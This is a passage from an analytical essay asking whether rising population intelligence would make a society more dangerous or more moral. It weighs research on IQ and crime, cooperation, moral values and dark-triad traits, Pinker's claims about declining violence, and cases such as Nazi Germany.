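A determined pessimist can reject the first step. If the world's average IQ fell to 85, the number of people with IQs above 160 would drop from 250,000 to about 2,300, and the formula would give a much lower risk. Torres half-jokingly recommends following the sea squirt, which eats its own brain. However, today's weapons would still exist, and the less intelligent people guarding them would also be worse at stopping natural pandemics. Bostrom and Ord rightly insist on counting the dangers that intelligence reduces as well as those it creates.

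Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. It would be odd if an average IQ of 100 were better than both 99 and 101, but much less odd if the best level lay somewhere between 100 and 190. The test may therefore support the first few years of the society's rise but not the thirtieth.

The speed of the rise is a separate problem, because laws, schools and police forces have adapted to people as they are. A rapid change in either direction could do damage even if there is nothing especially good about today's average. *HIA and X-risk part 2* uses this argument to answer the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord treat adjustment as a one-time burden that brings a permanent benefit, but a society that gains three points every year has to keep adjusting.

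The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) rejects the wording of Bostrom and Ord's test. He argues that they overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to answer it, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought.

### Whether morals should improve first

Persson and Savulescu would reduce the danger by changing what people want. They propose to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice with drugs, genetics or other biological methods, because people often know what is right but lack the will to do it. For example, they suggest making men in general more like those men whose empathy and aggression are closer to women's. In a 2008 paper, they wrote that such treatments should be compulsory if safe and effective. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who also fears that a few people could inflict terrible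 harm.

They also claim that moral teaching has improved people far more slowly than science and education have increased their knowledge. In the Oxford Martin School's essay, the journalist Ronald Bailey replies that England's murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to 0.6 in recent times. That 40-fold fall took seven centuries, while in the worked example the number of people able to release a plague grows 43-fold in five years.

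Moral enhancement would have the same trouble keeping up unless it were extremely effective. Suppose a treatment made everyone a tenth as likely to attempt a massacre. The risk in year ten would be about what it would have been late in year six without the treatment, a delay of around four years. Persson and Savulescu say that a very few malevolent people are enough to endanger everyone, but Harris points out that a treatment that only reduced malevolence would leave some of them. He also doubts that any drug could remove hatred of a minority without weakening the anger people should feel toward a torturer.

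Harris adds that while people wait for a morality drug that may never work, others die of diseases that smarter scientists could have cured. Gordon and Ragonese extend this objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, arguing that putting moral enhancement first would threaten moral enhancement itself, which also depends on scientific progress. Persson and Savulescu largely accept this in their 2011 paper. They deny that they want to put cognitive enhancement on hold, and ask why smarter scientists shouldn't spend some of their time looking for ways to make people morally better. They still disagree with Harris, mostly about whether such research could succeed.

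A 2014 post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, *Moral Enhancement Won't Work for the Very Reason It Is Claimed to Be Desirable*, raises a problem that more research might not solve. If people are morally defective, so are the people who would design moral enhancements and decide who has to take them. People can sometimes correct their own faults, as when a man who knows he drinks too much pours his whisky down the sink. But a government would be trying to control other people, and it might prefer to make them obedient rather than just.

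## What experiments and surveys show about intelligence and conduct

If intelligence weakens moral restraint, the most intelligent people should already behave worse than others. If knowledge improves people, the most intelligent should behave better, and if intelligence and values are independent, they should behave about the same. The experiments on numeracy and political bias tested one way in which intelligence might corrupt people, and most attempts to replicate the original result failed. Other researchers have compared people with high and low intelligence test scores more directly, looking at what they value, whether they are convicted of crimes, how they treat partners in games, and how callous or manipulative they are.

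### Moral values

The result that most favors the pessimists comes from the psychologists Zakharin and Bates, who found that more intelligent British adults endorse moral principles less strongly. Their questionnaire was based on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments come from a few basic intuitions. The original version covered care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, but PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that years of use exposed gaps in it. The revised version replaces fairness with equality and proportionality (the idea that people should get what they have earned), for a total of six foundations.

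Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, reports that Zakharin and Bates gave the revised questionnaire to 802 people in the United Kingdom. About two weeks later, 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. Zakharin and Bates then publicly registered their hypotheses and gave the same questionnaire and tests to another 857 people, bringing the number who completed both to 1,320.

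Zakharin and Bates compared four possibilities. Intelligence might be unrelated to moral values, or more intelligent people might endorse all six moral foundations more strongly. They might value care and equality more, which protect individuals, and value the foundations that hold groups together less. Or they might endorse all six less strongly, which Zakharin and Bates call the morality suppression model. Both samples fit this last model. People with higher test scores gave lower ratings even to care, although the differences were modest. The pattern was the same for men and women.

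One explanation, close to what the pessimists have in mind, is that moral intuitions are quick and emotional, and are weaker in people who habitually analyze things. But a lower rating doesn't mean worse conduct. Someone who thinks surgeons should earn more than waiters may score low on equality, and someone who thinks a corrupt government deserves no respect may score low on authority, but neither opinion makes a person more likely to steal.

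The lower ratings for care are harder to explain away. However, people differ in how readily they choose the strongest answer on any questionnaire. Someone who rarely agrees completely with anything would get low scores on all six foundations, the pattern Zakharin and Bates found. They didn't observe anyone's behavior, and they couldn't tell whether intelligence lowers the ratings or whether people with weak moral intuitions take up intellectual pursuits. The magazine GOOD rightly warned readers not to take the result as an argument that smarter people behave worse.

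Other questionnaires give more favorable results. PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* reports that Jeromy Anglim and Andrew Marty found weak links between higher ability and caring more about independence and the welfare of those around them. Both results could be true, since a person may give every moral statement a middling rating and still rank kindness above tradition.

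Attitudes and behavior can be related to intelligence in opposite ways. *The clashing nature of rebelliousness*, a study of 3,330 seventeen-year-olds, found that nontraditional attitudes were associated with higher intelligence and delinquent behavior with lower intelligence. Teenagers who reject tradition also tend to break rules more often, so someone predicting conduct from attitudes would have wrongly expected the more intelligent teenagers to be more delinquent.

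### Crime

Criminal records are a more direct measure of conduct, and they link higher intelligence to better behavior. *Intelligence and Crime*, an older encyclopedia article, puts the average IQ of offenders 8 to 10 points below everyone else's.

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, compared the intelligence test scores of 700,514 men, about four-fifths of all those born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975, with their convictions for violent crime from 1973 to 2009. Military service was compulsory, so nearly every man took the test at about 18. The crimes included homicide, assault, robbery, threats and arson, but not sexual offenses. Convictions were rarer at each higher level of ability. Among men with a full brother in the study, the 6.6% who had a violent conviction scored about 11 IQ points lower on average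 than the rest.

Poor families might raise sons who both do badly on tests and get into fights. Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, single motherhood and town size, which hardly changed the result. They also compared brothers, because two families with the same income can treat their children very differently. If the home explained the whole link, a man who scored lower than his brother would be no more likely than him to have a conviction.

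In 119,195 pairs of full brothers, the lower-scoring brother was still more likely to have a violent conviction, but the link was only about half as strong as among men in general. If a man has a 6% chance of a violent conviction, then in the statistical model a man who scored 15 IQ points higher would have a chance of less than 3% based on the comparison of men in general, and about 4% based on the comparison of brothers.

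Imperfect tests cause some of the weakening. Brothers tend to have similar scores, so luck on the day of the test makes up more of the difference between them, and this hides part of any real link. Frisell and colleagues calculate that luck can't explain all of the weakening. Something brothers share, such as how their parents treated them, probably contributes to both low scores and violence.

The link that remains when brothers are compared may not be an effect of intelligence either. Impulsiveness might explain it, because a boy who acts before he thinks may rush through the test and also hit someone who insults him. Brothers resemble each other in impulsiveness about as much as they do in intelligence, so comparing them doesn't remove its influence. Genes could also link intelligence and crime if the same ones affect both, even if neither causes the other. *Sons' Intelligence Linked to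 Fathers' Criminal History*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of more than a million Swedish men in which the sons of men with criminal records tended to have lower scores. The researchers attributed this to genes that father and son share rather than to the father's behavior.

*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) compared intelligence with nine official measures of offending among Finnish men born in 1987. Offending mostly fell in a straight line as ability rose, with some sign of a bend at the very lowest and highest scores. Among the 21,513 men, those in the lowest three of nine ability bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as those in the top three, according to the paper as quoted in Thompson's *Dull minds and criminal acts* (2015). If clever young men behaved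 much worse than average ones, we would expect offending to rise clearly well before the top band.

But courts can convict only people the police catch. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that less able offenders are easier to identify and do worse under interrogation, so conviction records probably exaggerate the link. For this to explain the whole Finnish gap, men in the lowest bands would have to be 3.6 times as likely to be convicted for the same behavior. That difference seems too large for detection alone to explain, especially since studies that ask people about their own crimes also find that less able people offend more.

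White-collar crime is a bigger omission. Frisell and colleagues did not count fraud or embezzlement, and few of the Finnish men would have had access to a company's accounts by the age of 21. Embezzlement usually requires a job handling other people's money, and employers mostly give those jobs to people with qualifications. A rise in intelligence might therefore reduce robbery and increase fraud, as Hunt guessed. The Swedish and Finnish records support his guess about ordinary crime but provide almost no evidence for or against the rest of it.

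### Cooperation

Experimenters can watch people directly and don't have to rely on the police. Their favorite tool for studying cooperation is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. *Trump, Paris, and the repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2017), an economics lecturer's blog post, tells the usual story with two criminals named Bonnie and Clyde. The police can prove only a minor offense, so they hold the two apart and offer each of them a lighter sentence for informing on the other. In the laboratory, players win points or money instead. In this example, each cell gives your points first and then your partner's:

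| | Your partner cooperates | Your partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If your partner cooperates, you get 5 points by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If your partner defects, you get 1 point by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for you in either case, and your partner can reason the same way. You both defect and get 1 point each, though you could have had 3 each by cooperating.

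Playing repeatedly changes this. Suppose that after each round, the same two people play another with probability δ, and that your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects forever. If you always cooperate, your expected total is 3/(1 − δ) points. If you always defect, you get 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, so your expected total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more. For example, it earns you an expected 12 points instead of 8 when δ is three-quarters, but 4 instead of about 5.3 when δ is one-quarter.

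In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos had people play the repeated game in two groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise similar. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first, but over time the more intelligent group came to cooperate almost all the time, while the other cooperated less. When another round was less likely, however, the two groups cooperated equally often.

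The more intelligent players seem to have been better at working out when cooperation was to their advantage. They were evidently not just nicer, or they would have cooperated more from the beginning and in the shorter games too. To resist the 5 points, a player has to think about later rounds and notice how the partner responds. In a later paper, *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), the same economists also formed groups that differed in conscientiousness or agreeableness. They again found that intelligence had a large and lasting effect on cooperation, and that the effect was strong when players had to weigh a quick gain against a later loss.

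The economist Garett Jones, whose work on national IQ Patel cites, had found a similar pattern without running an experiment. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared cooperation rates in 36 studies of the repeated game, run at American universities between 1959 and 2003, with each university's average score on the SAT, a college entrance test. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in the average. According to an extract from Jones's work on the economics website Econlib, students at the best universities cooperated about 15% more often than typical students. He thinks abler groups are patient and perceptive, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod advised players to be.

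Jones's comparison is weaker evidence about intelligence than the laboratory experiments. He had average scores for whole universities rather than the players' own scores, and universities with high averages also tend to have richer students. He checked whether other differences, such as a university being private or the experimenters paying in cash, could explain the result, but he couldn't check everything. Proto and colleagues largely avoided this problem by making their groups similar in other ways.

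Childhood may explain part of the connection outside the laboratory. In *What Childhood Leaves Behind*, a study of 24,140 British adults, people who had been disadvantaged as children had lower ability on average and were also less trusting. A comparison of more and less able adults is therefore partly a comparison of people who had easier and harder childhoods.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, also found that people cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they could see each other's intelligence scores, because the abler players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In a game where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the abler players tried to force the outcome they preferred. In the thought experiment everyone's score rises together, so the gaps that caused the distrust wouldn't grow.

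People can also cooperate to do harm. When Bonnie and Clyde cooperate, they both keep quiet and the police can't prove the serious crime. Members of a price-fixing cartel face the same choice every month, since each could make more money by secretly undercutting the others. If intelligence helps people keep profitable agreements, it should help cartels and gangs as well as honest businesses. The experiments are good evidence that smarter groups would miss fewer opportunities to benefit themselves, but much weaker evidence that they would treat outsiders well.

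### Malice

Psychologists use three traits, which they call the dark triad, to study people who might enjoy harming others or at least not mind it. Psychopathy involves a lack of empathy and remorse, often combined with impulsive or criminal behavior. Machiavellianism is a cold willingness to manipulate people, and narcissism is a sense of superiority with a need to dominate.

O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, pooled 48 samples with 10,313 people, nearly all from the United States and Canada. They tested the "evil genius" hypothesis, that clever people are more exploitative because they can get away with it, against the "compensatory" hypothesis, that less clever people are more exploitative because they can't succeed by honest means. Neither was well supported, since the average correlations between intelligence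 and the three traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) were close to zero, ranging from −0.05 to 0.03. Machiavellianism had a slight positive correlation with intelligence among students, about 0.08, but a slight negative one among other adults.

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) combined 143 studies and included prisoners, whom O'Boyle and colleagues had left out. Intelligence had correlations of about 0.02 with both Machiavellianism and narcissism, which chance could easily explain, and a weak negative correlation of −0.08 with psychopathy. The impulsive, lawbreaking side of psychopathy accounts for that link, while superficial charm and the tendency to manipulate seem to be unrelated to intelligence. Many psychopathy tests count a criminal history toward the score, so the correlation may partly reflect the one between intelligence and crime.

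Individual studies vary a good deal around these averages. When Michels combined the original data from seven studies, the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy in the 966 people was −0.32. This may be because each study had recruited people who resembled each other, which can hide a relationship that appears when the groups are combined. Michels suggests that the average from more than a hundred studies may still be more credible than the result from seven. Researchers at Clearer Thinking, a website that runs its own psychological studies, found effects similar to some of the larger ones in the two meta-analyses but aren't sure why their results differ from the averages. Dolan (2018), in *Evil geniuses?*, reported preliminary evidence from a single study that people who reason well are more Machiavellian.

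Researchers usually measure Machiavellianism and narcissism with self-report questionnaires. An intelligent manipulator can see which answers look bad and avoid them, so the questionnaires may underestimate how manipulative intelligent people are. Studies of psychopathy rely less on what people admit, but they often take place in prisons and so include only psychopaths who were caught.

Taken at face value, the results best fit the fourth view, that smarter people are more dangerous without being worse. On that view, malicious people should be about as common among the very able as among everyone else. O'Boyle and colleagues found roughly this for ordinary nastiness, as did Michels. The worked example about engineered plagues used the same assumption when it kept the share of able people who would try to release a plague constant at one in a million.

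But we can't tell from these studies whether one person in a million is willing to kill millions, or whether that proportion is the same at every level of intelligence. If such people are that rare, the 48 samples that O'Boyle and colleagues pooled probably don't include even one. A trait can be uncorrelated with intelligence in ordinary people while its rarest and worst form is much more or much less common among the brilliant.

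### Why the results may not carry over

All of this research compares people who were alive at the same time. It doesn't directly show what would happen if everyone's intelligence rose, because people would then be able to do more but would keep the same rank relative to each other.

Crime could depend on a person's ability or on his rank among others. Suppose a boy starts stealing because he is near the bottom of his class and employers always prefer somebody else. If everyone's IQ rose equally, he would still be near the bottom and have the same reasons to steal. But if he steals because he doesn't foresee the consequences, a 30-point rise in his IQ might stop him, however much his classmates also gain.

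We can't tell from the Swedish data which explanation is right, because the army reset the scale every year. A man with an average score in 1993 might have answered more questions correctly than a man with an average score in 1980, but Frisell and colleagues would have treated them as equally intelligent. The researchers measured where each man stood among others of his year, which stays the same in the thought experiment.

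If higher intelligence made everyone less violent at the rate Frisell and colleagues found when comparing brothers, the share of men with a violent conviction would fall from 6.6% to about 3% by year ten. This estimate depends on three untested assumptions: that intelligence itself causes the difference, that the effect comes from what people can do rather than how they rank, and that it continues at levels of intelligence that are now rare.

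The Swedish scale had nine bands, and the top one included everyone with an IQ above about 126. At three points a year, the imagined society's average would reach 127 by year nine, so more than half its people would be in that band. The study provides no data on differences within the band. A trend that holds from 80 to 126 might level off or reverse at 150, just as the link between age and height in children doesn't hold for adults.

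The other results have similar limits. In the cooperation experiments, the researchers set the rules and payoffs, and the players couldn't change them. Members of a much smarter society could invent new ways to cheat and new ways to catch cheats, and the laboratory results don't show which would spread faster.

Values may be the hardest case, because people depend on each other to uphold them. Today, a man who doesn't care much about loyalty still visits his sick uncle because the people around him care more and would think badly of him if he didn't. If everyone came to care a little less, perhaps nobody would expect the visit, and conduct could change far more than the modest differences between individuals suggest. But it might hardly change if people visit their uncles mainly because they are fond of them. To settle this, psychologists would need to follow a whole population as its scores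 rose, since comparing individuals can't show which would happen.

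## What a century of rising test scores shows about societies

The twentieth century, when average IQ rose by about 30 points, is the closest anyone has come to following whole populations as their scores increased. In the same hundred years, governments murdered millions of people in Germany, the Soviet Union and Cambodia, while many countries gave women the vote and abolished the death penalty. These events aren't much evidence that intelligence corrupts or improves people unless someone can connect them to the rise in scores.

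### Pinker's moral Flynn effect

In *A History of Violence*, a lecture about his book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker (2011) argued that violence has been falling for thousands of years, partly because of better reasoning.

He starts with schooling, which gets people used to abstract thinking, and points out that scores rose most on abstract questions, such as what an egg and a seed have in common. A Big Think review of the book adds that scores rose even faster on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns.

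People who think abstractly should then find it easier to imagine being somebody else. Flynn used to tell a story about arguing with his father over racial prejudice. He and his brother asked their father what he would think if he woke up black one morning. Their father said it was the dumbest thing they had ever said, and asked who they knew that had ever turned black. He wouldn't reason from a premise he knew to be false, which is the sort of failure Pinker calls "moral stupidity".

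Finally, people who can see a quarrel from the other side should be slower to start a fight and more willing to end one. Besides linking intelligence to crime and cooperation, Pinker cites evidence that more intelligent and better educated people are less likely to be racist or sexist. He also mentions that since 1946, fewer people have died in America's wars under presidents with higher estimated IQs, but that comparison covers only about a dozen presidents.

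The middle step of the argument has the least support. Pinker cites experiments by Daniel Batson and others, who found that reading a person's own words makes readers more sympathetic to that person and their group. This is evidence for the effects of reading, but a reader can feel sorry for a prisoner without being good at the pattern puzzles on IQ tests.

Some of the attitudes he counts are also open to dispute. Pinker reports that smarter people are more liberal, and in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015) he expects conservatives to object. A conservative could accept the correlation and deny that it shows any moral improvement. Falling violence is better evidence, because nearly everyone thinks it is good. These are some of the main figures from Pinker's lecture:

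| What fell | Earlier | Later | When it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent deaths, as a share of all deaths | about 15% in 20 prehistoric samples | about 3% in the twentieth-century world | as states spread, from about 5,000 years ago |
| Murder rate in England | medieval rate | about a fiftieth of that | from the Middle Ages onward |
| Crimes punishable by death in England | 222 | 4 | between the eighteenth century and 1861 |
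| Lynchings in the United States | about 150 a year | none | over the twentieth century |
| New wars among Western European countries | about two a year | none | after 1945 |

The prehistoric figure is the most disputed. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argues that Pinker's samples come from unusually violent sites, and *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence* describes killing as first increasing over human history and then declining.

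But the dates are a bigger problem for the moral Flynn effect than the numbers. The records of rising scores start in 1909, when the first three declines in the table had mostly happened already. Pinker himself uses dates in this way when he doubts that wealth ended judicial torture in the eighteenth century, because incomes in England were almost flat then. By the same test, the rise in IQ that psychologists measured can't have ended it either. He could answer that reasoning was already improving, since printing became 25 times more efficient by 1700 and most Englishmen could read by the end of the eighteenth century. That is plausible, but there are no IQ scores from that period to check it against.

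Even within the twentieth century, violence did not consistently fall as scores rose. Scores were already rising before 1945, when the two world wars killed tens of millions of people. The American murder rate doubled between 1960 and 1980, while American scores rose throughout. If Frisell and colleagues' comparison of brothers captured a true effect of ability, a gain of 30 points should roughly halve the number of men with violent convictions. Something else evidently outweighed any such effect during those twenty years.

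Pinker makes a fairly modest claim about the moral Flynn effect, saying that "the idea is not crazy", according to Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* The article itself is more confident. Flynn was more doubtful that the gains had made people wise. In the subtitle of *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, he promised to solve every outstanding problem "except enhancing wisdom".

### Whether war has declined

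Pinker's critics have concentrated on war. Adding the tallest man in the world to a sample of a thousand men barely changes the average height, but a single war can outweigh all the others in the record. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The Second World War killed about 73 million, and a future war could kill many more, so the average of past wars is a poor guide to the danger. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average is at least one and a half times the recorded one, because the record is too short to include the worst that could happen.

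They find that wars with at least 5 million deaths have come about 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of sixty years without one is e^(−60/93), or about 52%. So the lack of such a war in the decades before 2015 would not be unusual even if people were as warlike as ever.

*No peace in our time?*, a forum post, objects that the world has far more people than it used to, so the same level of violence should produce big wars more often. Cirillo and Taleb also give figures that adjust for this. When death tolls are scaled to today's population, wars that kill at least 10 million people come about 52 years apart on average, which makes the chance of seventy years without one about 26%. A gap that long would take some luck, but it isn't unlikely enough to prove that anything had changed.

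Scaling past death tolls to a modern population also scales up any errors in them, so a mistake about one Chinese census can make the distant past look much bloodier than it was. Historians have put the deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 13 million, which would be almost 400 million in a world of 7.2 billion. But that estimate may be ten times too high, because it depends on tax records and the rebellion may have killed or scattered the tax collectors.

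In their abstract, Cirillo and Taleb present their results as contradicting the claim that violence has declined. In the paper itself, they say the data are not evidence for or against a change, which seems the fairer conclusion.

Other statisticians are divided. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, counts ten large wars between states from 1914 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003. Clauset finds that chance could plausibly produce both runs, and that the peace would have to last at least another century to be statistically convincing. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), by Fagan, Knight and colleagues, does find real shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and around 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds that wars did not become more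 severe between 1816 and 2007 although the population grew enormously, which would mean less danger for each person. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) follows a suggestion of Pinker's by combining the deaths in 95 wars with the frequency of "anti-war" in books, to see whether attitudes changed at about the same time.

People have been wrong about the decline of war before. In his contribution to *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858, three years before the American Civil War began, that even "the most hasty reader of European history" could see war declining. Buckle, like Pinker, credited the growth of knowledge.

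The political scientist Bear Braumoeller wrote *Only the Dead* (2019) partly in answer to Pinker, though he says he wanted Pinker to be right. He told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had tested three meanings of "the decline of war" and found a decline in only one, beginning at the end of the Cold War. He also traced one of Pinker's graphs to an unpublished conference paper that contained six graphs, and only the one Pinker used showed war declining.

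Braumoeller doubts that better reasoning leads reliably to peace. The Enlightenment produced Kant's plan for perpetual peace, but also nationalism, revolutionary uprisings and wars to stop other wars. Pinker partly agrees, since he thinks ideology may have caused more violence than any other motive. If a movement promises a perfect society that will last forever, its followers can calculate that almost any number of murders is justified, and that calculation requires abstract reasoning. Khieu Samphan, head of state under the Khmer Rouge, had a doctorate in economics from the University of Paris.

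### Pinker's reply and the record since

This View of Life (2012) reported an earlier exchange, in which Pinker answered an essay by Taleb. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker points out that "the Long Peace" means only the near absence of war between great powers and between developed countries since 1945. He says he was describing the past and never claimed that another great war was impossible. He thinks luck is an unlikely explanation, because so much else changed too. Governments shortened military service, spent a smaller share of national income on their armies, mostly stopped annexing territory, and no longer planned for wars between, say, France and Germany.

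He adds that war is only one kind of violence. A world war could break out overnight, but nobody expects slave auctions to return that suddenly. The economist Michael Spagat agrees that much of the book would still hold even if its claims about war were false.

Pinker also concedes that wars may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive. This is the fourth view, that people can become more dangerous without becoming morally worse, and data on past deaths can't rule it out.

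Events have since weakened Pinker's case. In 2015 he told a Harvard audience that the decline in violence had reversed only in civil war, according to the World Economic Forum's *What’s really happening to global violence rates?* (2015). After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, he wrote that the Long Peace had been "brutally halted", according to Evangelicals Now's *Pinker’s ‘progress’* (2022).

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), an update from the leading database on armed conflict, counts 65 conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, puts the total above 255,000 and reports that deliberate killings of civilians rose from 14,200 to 76,500 in a year, mainly because of Sudan.

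These numbers are terrible, but they come to about 3 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide. Pinker's average for the twentieth century is about 60, although he includes famines that governments caused. It is reasonable to call 2025 both one of the worst years since the Cold War and much less deadly than a typical year of the twentieth century.

The recent increase in conflicts between states was also too fast to have been caused by changes in intelligence. The number of these conflicts quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, and average IQ can't have changed much in that time.

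### Nazi Germany

Intelligence does not reliably protect a society from evil. By 1933, when the Nazis took power, Germans had won more Nobel Prizes in science than the people of any other country.

The Nazis won under 3% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of people out of work. Voters can't have become much more or less intelligent in four years. After defeat and occupation, many of the same people became citizens of a stable West German democracy. A change in average intelligence doesn't explain either shift. At most, higher intelligence might have made Germans harder for the Nazis to win over.

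The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Dung cites, thinks it did have that effect on the most able people. In *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* (2023), he grants that many Nazis had doctorates and professorships but calls most of them mediocrities who resented their better colleagues. Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, and David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of his time, despised the Nazis. Aaronson treats the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as rare exceptions. He also argues that the Allies won partly because their decent behavior attracted clever people, including refugees who helped build the atomic bomb. He sees the war as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis and thinks the result should make us more optimistic.

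There were more exceptions than he suggests. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, supported Hitler from the 1920s and campaigned against what they called Jewish physics. Wernher von Braun, a party member and SS officer, designed the V-2 rocket, and thousands of concentration camp prisoners died in the program that built it.

The Nazis also dismissed Jewish scientists from their posts in 1933. Einstein didn't need an unusually good conscience to oppose people who wanted him dead. If we leave out everyone the Nazis persecuted, Aaronson has far fewer examples, and many of those people avoided open opposition. Planck disliked the regime but stayed on as president of Germany's main scientific society until 1937. He may also have rejected Nazism because he had worked with Jewish colleagues for decades, and another thirty IQ points wouldn't have given other people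 that experience.

Aaronson's observation is still some evidence against the idea that intelligence makes people better at rationalizing whatever their neighbors believe. If it did, we would expect more great scientists to have been enthusiastic Nazis. But bomb-builders and mathematicians are a tiny group, and educated Germans in general behaved no better than others. The historian Michael Kater found that about 45% of German doctors joined the Nazi Party, a much larger share than in the population as a whole. Ambition may explain much of this, since dismissing Jewish doctors created vacancies.

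In January 1942, fifteen officials met at a villa in the Berlin suburb of Wannsee to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them had doctorates, mostly in law. Doctorates were common among senior German officials, and a routine meeting might have included nearly as many, so the number isn't evidence that education made these men murderous. But their example shows that someone can have years of training in evidence and argument and still help plan genocide.

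Gustave Gilbert, an American psychologist at the Nuremberg trials, gave an intelligence test to 21 defendants, including some of the Nazi regime's leaders. They averaged 128, which is higher than about 97% of people. Scores ranged from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, to 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, the former head of the central bank. The court acquitted Schacht and sentenced Streicher, among others, to hang.

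The defendants' average IQ of 128 gives pessimists little support. People who rise to the top of a government are usually clever, and Gilbert had no comparison group, such as the British cabinet. He also couldn't test Hitler, Himmler or Goebbels, who were already dead. He used a German version of an American test, with norms from the 1930s. If we take the Flynn effect at face value, the same answers would earn about 25 points fewer today, which would put the average defendant only slightly above 100. Gilbert's results refute the idea that Nazi leaders were too stupid to know what they were doing, but they don't show how a population with an average of 128 on today's scale would behave.

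### When scores fell

If rising scores make people better or worse, falling scores should do the opposite. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied army test results for more than 730,000 Norwegian men. Average scores rose among men born between 1962 and 1975, then fell among those born up to 1991. The same rise and fall appeared in comparisons of brothers, so neither immigration nor a tendency for less intelligent parents to have more children can explain the decline. Something in the environment must have changed, perhaps schooling or the way young people spend their time, but the study can't identify it.

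Norway didn't become noticeably crueler as the men born after 1975 reached adulthood, from the early 1990s onward. Its murder rate was lower in the late 2010s than around 1990, and its parliament voted for same-sex marriage in 2008. Moral progress continued there without rising intelligence, so people who think rising intelligence drives it have to explain why.

They can reasonably reply that the drop was small. The comparison of Swedish brothers implies that losing three IQ points would raise the share of men with violent convictions by less than a tenth, which a change in policing could easily hide. Men with falling scores were also only part of the adult population, and older Norwegians still ran most of the country's institutions.

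Norway's worst crime since the Second World War happened in the same period. In 2011 Anders Breivik killed 77 people in one day, more than twice the number usually murdered in Norway in a year. We can infer almost nothing about the average Norwegian from his attack, and average test scores would not have helped predict it.

### What else changed

Much else changed while scores were rising, and any of it could have affected how people behaved. The wealth that helped to raise scores also paid for better courts and police, which reduce violence. Pinker credits institutions with much of the peace. The World Bank reports that he emphasized trade, democracy and international organizations, and in his lecture he added strong states that punish killers so that victims' families don't have to. Braumoeller thinks the agreements and alliances among groups of states matter more than human progress.

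Changes in health could also have produced a false connection between test scores and crime. Lead from gasoline and paint lowers children's IQs and probably makes them more impulsive. When a government removes the lead, scores should go up and crime should go down, even if neither affects the other.

Technology has both reduced killing and made it easier. Nuclear weapons may have frightened the great powers into keeping the peace. Surgeons now save many stabbing victims who would once have died, which lowers the murder rate without making anyone less violent. But the Nazis used radio to spread their propaganda and railways to carry their victims to the camps.

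Researchers can separate some of these causes. In Pacific Standard's *Big Ideas in Social Science*, Pinker describes studies that measure a possible cause in one period and wars in a later one, while holding other differences constant. This method works reasonably well for trade, because some pairs of countries trade a lot and others hardly at all. It is much harder to apply to intelligence, because scores rose in most industrial countries at about the same time, along with incomes and years of schooling.

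The effect of schooling is especially hard to separate from the effect of higher scores, because schooling can raise scores and also teach tolerance directly. A girl who spends twelve years in a classroom with children of other religions may learn to get along with them whether or not she becomes better at abstract reasoning.

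## Whether there would be a point at which society turned

The historical record doesn't show an average IQ at which societies turn evil. A skeptic might therefore challenge anyone who predicts corruption to name the year it happens. The skeptic might argue that today's society isn't evil, and that three more IQ points never turn a decent society evil. It would follow that next year's society won't be evil, nor will the one after that, and that people will still be decent when their average IQ reaches 190.

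### Why nobody may be able to name the year

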